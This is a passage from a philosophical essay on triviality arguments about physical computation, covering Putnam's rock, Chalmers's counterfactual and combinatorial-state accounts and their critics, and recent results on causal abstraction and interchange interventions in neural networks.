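People also respond to their surroundings, which an automaton without inputs cannot do. We can exclude the rock by requiring particular physical inputs and outputs, such as light reaching an eye and movements of a hand, but Putnam argues that this would reduce functionalism to behaviourism. An object with the right organs and behaviour would still run every program that could connect those inputs to those outputs, so its internal organization would not distinguish it from anything else that behaved the same way. Having a mind would then amount to being disposed to behave in certain ways, a view functionalists had hoped to improve on by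 taking into account what happens between input and output.

### Are the rock's states real states?

Being in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute of a particular period hardly seems to be a physical condition of a rock. Suppose the rock is drying after rain. Its conditions one second before and one second after 12:01 are almost identical, yet the construction puts the first in state a and the second in state b. It also puts the rock's drier condition at 12:02 in state a.

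*The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir 2022) describes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's requirement that physical states mapped to the same state of the automaton be physically similar, though not necessarily identical. This requirement would rule out Putnam's mapping.

It is hard to say what counts as similar. A rock changes so little in seven minutes that all the total states in a are very much alike, but they are no more like one another than they are like the states in b. We might therefore require the members of a group to resemble each other more than they resemble anything outside it, but we would still need to know which resemblances count. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could settle this, and he thinks we need an objective one if having a mind is an objective matter. In later work, as Shagrir reports, he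 tentatively suggested that the grouped states should form natural types or that a uniform mechanism should produce the transitions, but he conceded that it isn't obvious how to state either condition precisely.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar problem in 1928, long before the dispute about rocks. Bertrand Russell had held that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman objected that this would amount to knowing almost nothing, because any collection of enough things has any structure we like if we may choose the relations freely. In 1996 the philosopher Jack Copeland proved that, under liberal rules of labelling, any object with enough distinguishable parts runs any program. According to Schweizer (2019) in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, Copeland observed that his proof is essentially Newman's objection in different notation.

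Two later proposals are meant to restrict the grouping without relying on an intuitive sense of similarity. Matthias Scheutz suggested taking the physical types from an established theory, such as the theory of electrical circuits, which specifies the quantities that matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the "robust mapping account" that Anderson and Piccinini published in 2024 instead requires each physical state to be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state we map it to. Putnam's rock fails this test because knowing that it is in s₅ tells us that the run has reached its fifth step, while knowing only that it is in computational state A does not.

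So some restriction on grouping has a good case behind it, even if philosophers don't agree on which. A somewhat vague restriction would do little harm to computational explanation, since neuroscientists can usefully sort a cell's conditions into firing and resting even if a few are hard to classify. Vagueness is more of a problem for computational sufficiency, because without an exact standard for how similar conditions must be to be grouped together, there may be no exact answer to whether certain things have minds.

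### Labels that come after the fact

Copeland himself objects that someone has to supply the computation before the mapping can exist. In his example, which uses Searle's wall, we record the contents of a real computer's registers at each step and then label parts of the wall to match the record. Scheutz, in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, lists the faults that Copeland found. All the computing took place outside the wall, and the labels came afterwards. The labels apply only to the period of the recording, and they don't support counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. Copeland accepts a labelling as "honest" only if it doesn't come after the fact and it makes the right counterfactuals true.

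With the traffic light, for instance, we had to work out the run ourselves before we could fill in the table's last column. If the automaton had tested whether some large number is prime, we would have had to finish the test before we knew which of the rock's states to label "prime", so we could not have learned anything about the number by watching the rock.

But the fault can't simply be that the labels come late. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar machine may have to watch it for an hour before working out which voltages stand for 0 and which for 1, and the machine was computing during that hour. The engineer's labels will still be correct tomorrow, when the machine does something else, but the rock's labels cover only the seven minutes we used to make them, and we would need new ones at 12:08. So Copeland's complaint about timing is a good one when the mapping fits only what has already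 happened, though his demand for counterfactuals is a better way to put it.

A mapping that covers only a limited period is not always faulty. Scheutz distinguishes between a program that could run on an object and one that is running on it. A laptop destroyed at 12:07 was still running its program at 12:06.

Scheutz also tried to build a mapping that meets both of Copeland's conditions, this time for automata with inputs. He treats an object's boundary as the place where it receives inputs and its interior as the place where it has its states. He divides a period into an endless series of intervals, so that an input of any length will fit. The boundary's condition during a given interval counts as the next letter of the input, and the interior's next condition counts as the state that the automaton's table prescribes. Scheutz argues that this scheme isn't devised after the fact, because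 the labelling rule is the same for every possible input. He adds that the laws of physics cause each transition.

The scheme avoids Copeland's first condition only in a technical sense. Suppose the input could be either 0 or 1. The same boundary condition counts as whichever one we say the input was, so the input makes no difference to what the object does. Scheutz acknowledges that inputs and boundary conditions have no systematic relation and that his labels are defined for only one particular input at a time. He concludes that the demand for counterfactuals is "vacuously satisfied". This is the weak point, because a condition about what would happen with other inputs rules nothing out if the labelling omits those inputs. Scheutz took his example as evidence that philosophers still needed a better theory of implementation, and didn't conclude that walls really run every program.

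### One run is not a whole machine

Chalmers thinks the real mistake lies in the conditionals. Under Putnam's mapping, whenever the rock was in a between 12:00 and 12:07, b came next (except in the last minute, which has no successor in the period). This is a material conditional, which is true as long as a never in fact occurred without b following. Chalmers requires a stronger conditional, that if the system *were* in a, however it got there, it *would* go into b. The rock fails this counterfactual condition in two ways.

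The first failure concerns transitions that did occur. The collection s₂ contains only the exact total states that the rock passed through between 12:01 and 12:02. If the sunlight had been slightly brighter during that minute, the rock could have been in other total states, which belong to neither a nor b, so a would not have led to b. We can't easily fix this by adding nearby total states to s₂, because the rock's states just before 12:01 are also nearby and belong to s₁. The transitions are unreliable because the rock is open to its surroundings, which Putnam also relied on to prove that it never repeats a state.

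Putnam's omniscient being doesn't solve the problem. It predicts b from the boundary conditions during the second minute, which already include the sunlight's effect on the rock in that minute. Chalmers objects that this information is illegitimate. For a to cause b, a and the laws of nature, perhaps with the surroundings during the first minute, must determine that b comes next. With the later conditions added, the claim is almost as trivial as saying that the rock's state in the second minute is fixed if we fix it.

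The second failure concerns transitions that never occurred. The traffic light's table has a line taking flashing to red, but no state of the rock corresponds to flashing. If we arbitrarily choose one, such as the rock's condition if someone had painted it blue, we have no reason to think that a blue rock would then have gone into s₃ or s₆. A material conditional hides this problem because it is true simply because the rock was never blue. Chalmers therefore strengthens the definition of implementation. Every state of the automaton must correspond to some physical state, and for every line of the table, being in the first physical state must cause the system to go into the second.

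A trace is the sequence of states that a machine goes through on one run. Chalmers, who credits the observation to Joseph O'Rourke, says that Putnam matched the rock only to a trace of the automaton. Any working copy of an automaton will produce the right trace when it starts in the right state, but something that produces that trace isn't necessarily a working copy. A second traffic light that goes from flashing to green instead of red would have the same trace as the first when there is no power cut, so the rock matches both equally well. The controller at a real junction implements only one of the two tables, and an engineer can find out which by cutting the power.

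The difference is hard to see in Putnam's example, because a run of ABABABA uses both lines of a two-line table. The rock fails there only because its transitions are unreliable. The difference is greatest for the programs that matter to computationalists, because in any seven minutes a person uses only a tiny part of their ability to think, remember and answer questions. A grouping of the rock's states might match the thoughts the person had, but it would leave out almost everything they could have thought if someone had spoken to them.

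This reply to Putnam is a decisive defense of computational explanation. A capacity, such as the ability to recognize faces, includes what someone would do with faces they never meet, so a trace cannot explain it. Defenders of computational sufficiency can make the same reply, but they have to accept the odd consequence that whether something has a mind depends partly on what it would have done in situations that never arise.

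### Are counterfactuals too vague?

Putnam anticipated this kind of objection and answered it in the body of his book. He considers the requirement that the system would not have gone into state b if it had not been in state a. On the philosopher David Lewis's analysis of causation, causes have to satisfy counterfactuals like this one. The counterfactual is true if b does not occur in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the system was not in a. Putnam replies that possible worlds and degrees of similarity between them are even vaguer than the notion we are trying to explain.

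Chalmers answers that his condition is of a different kind. It requires the system to go into b in all situations where it is in a, or perhaps in most of them. It doesn't concern what would have happened without a, and it doesn't rank situations by how similar they are to the actual one. We ordinarily expect a law to hold across situations in this way. Two bodies, for example, attract each other with a certain force whenever they have the relevant masses. If they did so only from 12:00 to 12:07 today, because of unusual surroundings, nobody would call it a law of gravity.

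The reply succeeds against the argument Putnam gave, though it doesn't remove all the vagueness. Scheutz points out that a PC stops working correctly in a strong magnetic field, so real computers don't make the right transitions in every situation either. Chalmers allows a restriction that excludes extraordinary surroundings, but someone would have to say which surroundings are extraordinary. We can still tell a PC from Putnam's rock without an exact boundary, because the PC needs protection from unusual conditions, while even a small change in the sunlight would stop the rock from making the right transitions.

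Schweizer would rather keep the simple mapping account as it is. He accepts that the pail runs the program for a human mind but denies that this is enough to give the pail a mind. He sees nothing like the thesis of computational sufficiency in the other sciences. Geologists, for example, have no simple sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate. Like Egan, he would start from what organisms can do, and a pail of water does nothing that needs explaining. He adds that nobody thinks the simple mapping account threatens electrical engineering. His position protects computational explanation but gives up the thesis that Putnam was attacking.

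Anyone who wants to keep computational sufficiency still needs a condition stronger than the counterfactual one. Chalmers himself showed that an object meets the counterfactual condition for every automaton without inputs if it contains one part that reliably keeps time and another that stays wherever we set it.

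## A rock with a clock, a dial and a record of its inputs

Chalmers calls part of a system a clock if it goes through the same series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial if it stays where we set it and has as many positions as we need. In a rock, radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks on the surface as the dial. He thinks that most physical systems contain both, so his result about automata without inputs is almost as strong as Putnam's.

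### The traffic light again

Putnam's grouping failed for the traffic light because a little more sunlight could have disrupted the rock's transitions, and because no state of the rock corresponded to flashing. Adding a clock keeps the transitions reliable when the sunlight changes, and adding a dial provides a state that can correspond to flashing.

Let [i,j] be the state of the rock when its clock reads i and its dial is at position j. Nothing else about the rock affects the label, so a warm rock and a cold rock are both in [3,1] if the clock reads 3 and the dial is at 1. Sunlight no longer matters, because [1,1] leads to [2,1] and then to [3,1] in any weather.

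Suppose the dial is in fact at 1 throughout. We map [1,1] to green, where the light starts, and map the states that follow it to amber, red, green and so on. Flashing never comes up, so we move to a dial position that the rock isn't using. We map [1,2] to flashing, [2,2] to red, because red follows flashing, and continue from there:

| Clock reading | Dial at 1 (the actual run) | Dial at 2 (never used) |
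|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Flashing |
| 2 | Amber | Red |
| 3 | Red | Green |
| 4 | Green | Amber |
| 5 | Amber | Red |
| 6 | Red | Green |
| 7 | Green | Amber |

Green therefore covers [1,1], [4,1], [7,1], [3,2] and [6,2]. If the automaton had states that appeared in neither column, we would start a new column for each until none were missing.

We can now check every line of the light's table. In both columns, amber comes directly below green, red below amber, and green below red. The only state that counts as flashing is [1,2], and from there the rock would go to [2,2], which counts as red. The bottom row must be followed by an eighth clock reading, the eighth by a ninth, and so on. Chalmers deals with this by giving the clock an endless series of states, which he thinks most continuous physical systems probably contain.

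An engineer could cut the power to tell apart two traffic lights with different rules for flashing. That test no longer helps with the rock, because we could fill in the last column differently for a light that goes from flashing to green, and the rock would implement that light too.

Chalmers concludes from this that automata without inputs are the wrong machines for describing a mind. He doesn't regard it as a problem for computationalism. Each state of such an automaton has exactly one successor, so its states form chains that end in loops, and a clock with a dial has enough structure to match any collection of chains. What a person thinks next, by contrast, depends on what they see and hear. A wind-up toy might go through the same sequence of states as a person, but it could not have responded to different inputs. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disagrees with Chalmers on the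 separate question of whether unused abilities matter to experience.

Some people may have no working senses and no ability to move, yet still have minds. Chalmers answers that such a person does have inputs if we draw the boundary further in, at the optic nerve or the visual cortex. Even if nothing is stimulating the person's visual cortex now, stimulating it would change their internal state in complicated ways.

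### A notebook that tests for primes

A clock and dial aren't enough once the system takes inputs. When the desk lamp is dark, it must light if we press the button and stay dark if we don't. But the clock goes from reading 1 to reading 2 either way. Reading 2 would have to count as lit in one case and dark in the other, and a mapping can't assign both to one physical state.

The difficulty disappears if different inputs always leave the object in different physical states. Chalmers therefore adds an input memory, a part that goes into a distinct state for every possible sequence of inputs. It could be a notebook in which someone writes down each input, or a surface on which every input leaves its own mark. For the lamp, we map the empty notebook to dark, "press" to lit, "press, press" to dark again, and "press, no press" to lit. In general, we work out which state the automaton reaches after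 each possible sequence of inputs, and map the notebook containing that sequence to that state. If no sequence of inputs leads to some state, we set the dial to a new position and repeat the process with that state as the starting state.

Any system with a dial and an input memory provably implements every finite-state automaton that has the same input-output dependencies as the system. These dependencies cover what the system would output for every possible series of inputs, not just the series it actually receives. A rock still doesn't implement most automata, because it lacks the right dependencies, but the result has a strange consequence for systems that do have them.

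A box could output 0 whatever number we enter. A second device could accept any whole number up to 100 and work out whether it is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on, but output 0 at every step and at the end, whatever the result. The two devices would have the same input-output dependencies, although only the second does arithmetic.

We can add to the box a dial for entering numbers and a notebook that records each input, or a blank at each step when nobody enters anything. If we enter 9, we map the record "9" to the tester's state of having just received 9, "9, blank" to having found that 2 does not divide 9, and "9, blank, blank" to having found that 3 does. If we had entered 7, the notebook would have contained a 7, and we would have mapped its later pages to the steps of testing 7. Every counterfactual the definition requires is true, so the box implements the prime-tester even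 though no part of it divides anything. Chalmers calls this result "quite counterintuitive" but accepts that it follows from the definition.

The construction works because nothing limits which physical states we may group together. Campero and colleagues say the same freedom is why even a complete counterfactual structure can be mapped onto a system. Excluding the notebook because it has no effect on the box's outputs would also exclude the calculations inside a real prime-tester of this kind, which outputs 0 whatever their results. Chalmers leaves open whether a condition of causal relevance could exclude the notebook but not the real calculations.

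### From functionalism back to behaviourism

Putnam argued that if we fix an object's inputs and outputs, functionalism turns into behaviourism. His proof didn't establish this, because it ignored inputs that the object never received. Giving the object a memory of its inputs comes close to establishing it. Suppose two people would behave identically in every situation, though their brains work quite differently. If each carries a video camera that records everything they encounter, and a dial in a pocket, then each implements every automaton that produces their shared behaviour. If having a mind consists in implementing one of these automata, then carrying these devices makes the two people mentally alike, which is hard to believe.

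Block's giant lookup table raises the same problem. The table lists what to say or do after every possible history of inputs, so it could produce a person's behaviour without any reasoning. It might also implement every automaton with that behaviour, because its current place in the list records all its past inputs. A real table would be finite, so it would eventually run out of entries. Chalmers asks whether a human with a finite lifetime is any different, and he finds it troubling that even an infinite table would be as conscious as a person.

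He also gives a second argument for the slide to behaviourism, one that needs no cameras. It depends on a theorem about automata and a principle about minds:

1. Any two finite-state automata with the same input-output dependencies implement a common, simpler automaton with those dependencies.
2. If a system implements two automata that are each enough to produce its behaviour, and the more complex one implements the simpler one, then the system's mental properties come from the simpler one. The extra structure is only a detail of how the system works.
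3. So any two systems with the same behaviour have the same mental properties, if finite-state automata are the basis of the mind.

For the prime-tester, the simpler automaton has one state and always outputs 0. Premise 2 therefore implies that the tester's arithmetic could not matter to any mental properties it had. This makes the premise less attractive than it first seems. We can reasonably ignore extra structure such as the make of a chip, but functionalists and behaviourists disagree about whether we can also ignore the steps of a calculation. Chalmers says that a functionalist must reject either the principle or finite-state automata, and he replaces the automata.

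### Machines whose states have parts

A state of a finite-state automaton has no internal structure. "Having found that 3 divides 9" is a single named item, and the automaton's table doesn't specify where the 3 is or what happens to the 9. Chalmers thinks this is why the notebook can stand in for the tester. His combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, has states made of components, which he writes as a list [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ]. Each component can take a limited number of values, and a rule for each component determines its next value from the old values of all the components and any inputs.

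A physical system implements a CSA if it meets two conditions:

1. We can assign each component its own region of the system, and map the physical conditions of that region to the values of the component. We also map the system's inputs and outputs to those of the CSA.
2. For every line of the CSA's table, if the regions were in conditions that map to the old values and the system received the corresponding inputs, this would cause the regions to go into conditions that map to the new values and cause the system to produce the right outputs.

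A CSA with 100 components, each either 0 or 1, and no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ total states, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A finite-state automaton could go through the same states with a single label for each. A clock and a dial would implement that automaton, because we could match each of its states to any group of physical states we chose. To implement the CSA, we have to sort the conditions of each of 100 physical regions into two groups, and the same 200 groups must work for every combination. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations must lead to the right next value in each of the 100 regions, which makes about 1.27 × 10³² requirements.

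An engineer can still build such a machine, because each component usually depends on only a few others. If each component's next value depends on itself and two neighbours, the engineer has to get eight cases right per component, or 800 for all 100 components. Once the components respond correctly in those 800 cases, all 2¹⁰⁰ states of the machine have the right successors. Something without parts that interact this way has no comparable shortcut.

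Putting a notebook in each region doesn't help. Suppose the rule for the first component is to copy the second. The notebook in the first region records that region's past and the new input, so its next page will be the same whether the second component is now 0 or 1. But that page would have to count as 0 in one case and 1 in the other. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* similarly argues that a rock mapped onto a mind lacks the mind's pattern of responses to interventions unless the rock's physical organization updates the relevant variables when one of them changes.

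### Records that outgrow the universe

Chalmers himself found a way around this difficulty. At each step, we could copy the contents of every notebook into every other notebook. Each region's condition would then contain the system's complete previous state, so we could choose a value for it without conflict. But the notebooks would grow quickly. With three components, each record becomes at least three times as long at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. With 100 components, it would grow in forty steps by a factor of 10⁸⁰, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

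So no object anyone could build will implement a complex CSA in this way for more than a moment. How much it matters that such a system is logically possible depends on how strong a thesis about minds we defend. If the laws of nature connect the right computation with a mind, a system that those laws rule out is not a counterexample. If the connection must hold in every logically possible world, the growing notebooks would have minds in worlds with room for them. Chalmers would rather say that they don't really implement the CSA. But his proposal that a uniform mechanism should produce the transitions may not exclude them, because copying everything into every notebook could itself count as a uniform mechanism.

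The requirement of separate regions has a different problem, though some such requirement is necessary, because without it one part could count as many. Consider a dial with positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. We could say that one switch is on when the dial is at 2 or 3, and another is on when the dial is at 1 or 3. Each combination of switch settings then corresponds to a dial position, though there are no switches. By the same method, a single part with 2¹⁰⁰ states could count as 100 components, and a CSA would be no harder to implement than a finite-state automaton.

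But some ordinary computers would fail a requirement that components occupy separate regions. A computer with virtual memory moves a stored value to wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to its location, so no fixed region belongs to that value. Chalmers suggests that the computer implements a more complicated CSA, which includes the pointers and stands in an appropriate mathematical relation to the original. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, instead proposes a test of independence based on information. Such a test seems to suit computers better, since what matters is whether the components can vary separately, not where they are.

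### Chalmers's critics

*Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak 2012) appeared in a symposium on Chalmers's theory of computation. Sprevak says cognitive science needs a theory of implementation that is clear and blocks the triviality arguments. The theory also shouldn't mention anyone's beliefs or interests, since cognitive science hopes to explain minds in terms that don't already presuppose them. The idea that a physical system only has to mirror a computation is clear and doesn't mention minds, but it doesn't block the triviality arguments. Sprevak credits Chalmers with great progress in repairing this idea, but objects that the repaired theory is not general enough, leaves some key relations unclear, and still doesn't block triviality.

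The complaint about generality is easiest to see with ordinary software. Chalmers defines implementation for CSAs and plans to translate everything else into one. The translation is simple for Turing machines, but for programs in languages such as C or LISP, he says only that it is more complex and possible in principle. Virtual memory shows how the three complaints are connected. The theory excludes some real computers if we insist on separate regions, but if we relax that requirement, we need a precise account of the "appropriate relation" to exclude Putnam's mappings.

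*Computational Implementation* (2016) holds that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes the system, which must move reliably between computational states as the model's instructions specify. Each kind of machine can then be described in its own terms, without translation. This account is more general than Chalmers's theory, but it is less helpful in explaining what makes a physical condition a computational state. Sprevak thinks we will eventually need to explain that, since he doubts that implementation is a basic ingredient of the universe alongside particles and forces.

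Curtis Brown argued in the same symposium that CSAs are not a model of computation in the usual sense, because they don't represent algorithms clearly and are too powerful. A component's next value can depend in any way on the whole previous state, so a rule could set one component to 1 exactly when the other ninety-nine encode a prime number. Such a machine would test for primes in a single step. With infinitely many components and no further restrictions, a CSA could even "compute" functions that no Turing machine can compute.

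Chalmers had limited his discussion to finite CSAs, which avoids the uncomputable functions. The single-step machine is a problem mainly for computational explanation. A system that implemented it would have to respond to primes, so nobody could trivially attribute it to a rock. But a psychologist who described the brain with such a rule would explain nothing about how people recognize primes. Useful descriptions divide the work into small steps, which the definition of a CSA doesn't require.

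Scheutz's more basic objection is that theories which match physical states one for one with computational states allow unwanted implementations. He would instead use bisimulation, a relation between two machines in which each can match every move the other makes, step by step. This makes implementation more precise and independent of how many internal states a machine has. But if the moves are inputs and outputs, the prime-tester and the box that always outputs 0 match each other perfectly. Treating them as performing the same computation leads back towards behaviourism, which Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid.

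In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers still argued that implementation is objective. His proposal that the grouped physical states should form natural types would at least exclude the overgrown notebooks, whose groups have nothing in common except the values we want them to have. But it doesn't yet meet Sprevak's demands. It is hard to say what makes a type natural without appealing to what people find natural, and a theory that made that appeal would explain minds partly in terms of minds.

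### How many automata are left?

We can measure how much the counterfactual condition excludes by counting tables. Consider a device with ten states and one button, which we either press or don't press at each step. Its table has twenty lines, and each line could lead to any of the ten states, so there are 10²⁰ possible tables. As wired, the device follows one of them. We may name its states in any order, which gives 3,628,800 possibilities, and we may swap the names of the two inputs, which doubles that number. So the device implements at most 7,257,600 of the ten-state tables, or fewer than one in thirteen trillion, and these are all the same table with different names.

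The fraction shrinks as devices get larger. With N states and one button there are N²ᴺ possible tables, but at most Nᴺ ways to assign the device's states to an automaton's states, and a few ways to assign the inputs. So even for automata whose states have no parts, the counterfactual condition limits any finite device to a tiny fraction of the automata it could implement if someone rearranged its causes and effects.

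This is compatible with the result about the notebook, because the count compares a device with automata of its own size. A notebook with room for a long history has far more states than a prime-tester for numbers up to 100, so it can implement the tester and every other small automaton with the same behaviour. The count also assumes that we have divided a physical thing into a definite list of states. This is reasonable for a laptop, whose makers designed it to have such states, but harder to justify for a brain or a rock.

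A tiny fraction of an enormous number can still be enormous, so an object may implement a great many computations. An absolutist about implementation would object that it should implement only one, or close to one, but neither of the computationalist's theses requires that. Chalmers points out that a single computer can run several programs, and he expects the brain to implement many automata at different levels of detail, each of which can explain something different. He accepts that a computer running two sufficiently complex programs might have two minds, in which case we should attribute a mind to a system together with a CSA, not to the system alone.

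How much the remaining triviality matters depends on how we describe the mind. Almost everything implements very simple CSAs, but that is harmless because nobody thinks a two-state cycle is enough for a mind. If minds depend on finite-state automata with inputs and outputs, then a lookup table or a person with a video camera can implement the right automaton without the right internal workings. This is a serious problem for computational sufficiency, but less serious for computational explanation, because psychologists can study how long people spend on a problem, which mistakes they make, and which parts of the system affect which. If minds depend on complex CSAs, rocks and walls no longer qualify. A typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, as Sprevak notes in setting out Searle's argument, but no number of moving atoms is enough unless separate parts of the wall would affect one another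 in the way the CSA requires.

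## An untrained neural network that fits any algorithm

Unlike rocks and walls, artificial neural networks have many separate parts that affect one another in complicated ways. Researchers can also record and change the activity of every part, which nobody can yet do with a brain. If implementation depends on causal structure, as Chalmers holds, we should be able to find out which algorithm a network implements by intervening on its parts. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such interventions can confirm any algorithm for a task the network performs, provided we can map the network's states to the algorithm's in any way we like.

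### One swap in a small network

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit, or neuron, uses a set of weights to calculate a number, called its activation, from the previous layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights.

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when an algorithm describes such a system. We choose a map that aligns each internal variable of the algorithm with something in the network. The algorithm describes the network under that map if setting a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always have the same effect. Researchers usually test this with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations aligned with a variable. Then they run it on another input, the base, but replace the base's activations with the recorded ones before the later layers run. They make the same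 swap for the algorithm's variable and compare the two outputs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The algorithm copies two truth values into variables V₁ and V₂, and outputs "true" if both are true. The network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with 1 for true and 0 for false. With rounded weights, it calculates:

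- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output counts as "true". The input (1, 1) produces activations of 0.60 and 1.28 and an output of 0.08, which is true. The input (0, 1) produces −0.34 and 0.94 and an output of −1.20, which is false. The network's output is correct for all four possible inputs.

Suppose we align V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source:

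1. In the algorithm, V₁ is false for the base and true for the source. V₂ is already true, so after the swap the algorithm outputs "true".
2. In the network, we replace the base's h₁ of −0.34 with the source's 0.60 and leave h₂ at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false.

The algorithm therefore doesn't describe the network under this alignment. But the first layer of weights only rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate (h₁, h₂) back, we get two quantities, y₁ and y₂, that equal the original inputs. We can align V₁ with y₁ instead. Swapping y₁ turns the base's (0, 1) into (1, 1), and rotating that forward again gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28. The output is 0.08, which counts as true, as the algorithm requires.

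Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. With four inputs, there are sixteen pairings of base and source. The network and the algorithm agree on fifteen of them (94 per cent) when we align V₁ with h₁, and on all sixteen when we align it with y₁. In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so researchers use an automatic search that adjusts the rotation to raise the accuracy.

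### A map that contains the answers

A rotation is a very restricted kind of map. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if we allow any one-to-one map between a layer's activations and a new set of coordinates. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. We could list all the possible inputs one after another, as we could with texts or digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
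3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some pattern of activations leads the network to give that answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Given these assumptions, for any algorithm that performs the task, there is a map that makes the algorithm agree with the network under every interchange intervention. The proof builds the map one layer at a time, in two steps.

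The first step assigns new coordinates to each pattern of activations that an input actually produces. It chooses them so that any single coordinate identifies the whole pattern, which is always possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. Each coordinate then identifies the input, so we can read the value of any variable we like from it.

The second step deals with swaps. Replacing one of the base's coordinates with the source's usually gives a combination that no input produces, so it has no activations assigned to it yet. The proof works out what the algorithm would output after the swap, then assigns the combination to activations from which the network gives that output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. There are infinitely many of them, so each combination can have its own.

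Chalmers's notebooks worked in a similar way. Every region of the system held a record of the whole, and the notebooks soon became too large to fit in the universe. A single real-valued coordinate can hold a record of any length because it has endlessly many digits, but computers don't store real numbers exactly. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, too few to distinguish all the texts a language model might receive. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that actual networks have this problem.

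### Trained and untrained networks

The experiments are harder to dismiss. In one task, a network receives four items, each a list of four numbers, and has to determine whether the items are equal in both the first pair and the second pair, or in neither. Sutter and colleagues trained networks with three layers of sixteen neurons until they answered more than 99 per cent of cases correctly, then compared the networks with three algorithms. The first algorithm computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. The second computes only whether the first pair is equal before giving the answer. The third only copies the first item before doing everything else in a single step.

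They tried three classes of map. The simplest uses the neurons as they are, the second allows rotations, and the third allows non-linear maps, which are small neural networks that can run in reverse. They fitted the maps to 1.28 million interventions and tested them on new ones.

With rotations, accuracy for the two equality algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its comparisons. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Non-linear maps also reached more than 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50. But accuracy for the copying algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every class of map. A non-linear map could match this algorithm on more than 99 per cent of a set of 1,000 interventions, but never on more than 55 per cent of the full set. The researchers concluded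 that their maps were probably too small for the complicated function in the proof.

In another experiment, the researchers trained each network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew the right answer beforehand. One algorithm was "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C are comparisons, and the other was "B and (A or C)", which is logically equivalent but has different intermediate steps. When the researchers used rotations on the second layer, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly and the other only about 75 or 65 per cent of the time, depending on the network, so they could tell the networks apart. Non-linear maps removed almost all of the difference, so a researcher who relied on them couldn't have discovered which steps a network had learned.

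The last task used four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 million to 410 million adjustable weights. A model reads about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. The text breaks off just before naming the person Kristi gives it to, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learn the task during training, but non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes.

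An untrained model can get a perfect score on a task it can't do because every test includes a swap, which sends the model's activations through the map and back before they reach the later layers. The researchers had fitted the map to a million interventions labelled with the algorithm's answers, and it can return whatever activations make those layers produce the right name. Much of the computing therefore seems to happen in the map. Copeland similarly complained that when we label a wall to match a computer's record, all the computing happens outside the wall.

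### What the network contributes

Putnam's mapping covered a single run of an automaton without inputs. Chalmers's clock and dial satisfied the counterfactual condition, but only for automata whose states have no parts. The map in the new theorem covers every input and every swap, and gives each variable its own coordinate. The result is weaker than Putnam's in one respect, because the network must already perform the task. So it doesn't imply that a rock runs a face-recognition program, or that a network trained to add also plays chess.

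The proof uses Putnam's method. He worked out the automaton's next state and labelled the rock's next minute accordingly. In the proof, one likewise works out the algorithm's output and chooses activations that lead to it. The network only keeps different inputs distinct and is able to give each answer, while the map connects the inputs to the answers.

Egan defended computational explanation by arguing that scientists don't start with a computation and look for something that implements it. But some researchers who study neural networks do, choosing an algorithm and then searching for a mapping to the network's activations. Méloux and colleagues (2025) call this strategy "what-then-where" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Egan's defence still excludes rocks, because they have no ability that needs explaining, but it doesn't help us choose between two algorithms that might each explain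 something a network can do.

Chalmers's requirement that each component occupy its own physical region would exclude the theorem's maps, whose coordinates mix all the neurons in a layer. But it would also exclude the harmless rotation in the two-neuron network. Trained networks tend to spread each piece of information over many neurons, and maps that left the neurons unmixed generally gave the lowest accuracy in the experiments. The requirement is therefore a problem for ordinary trained networks as well as for awkward exceptions like virtual memory.

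### Accepting the result

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that a system implements an algorithm if we can translate the system's states one-to-one into new variables, and then group those variables so that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the result. Their definition leaves open which translations to allow. Faced with the theorem, they are inclined to allow all of them.

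Two circuits that take four inputs, each 0 or 1, show how permissive this is. The first compares the first two inputs, compares the last two, and then compares the results. In the second, one part compares the first two inputs and another calculates the final answer from all four in one step, so neither part compares just the last two. But the two parts agree exactly when the last two inputs match. If we translate "the last two match" as "the two parts agree", the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm. To change the first comparison's result without changing the second's, we have to fix the first part's value and rewire the other part to ignore the first two inputs.

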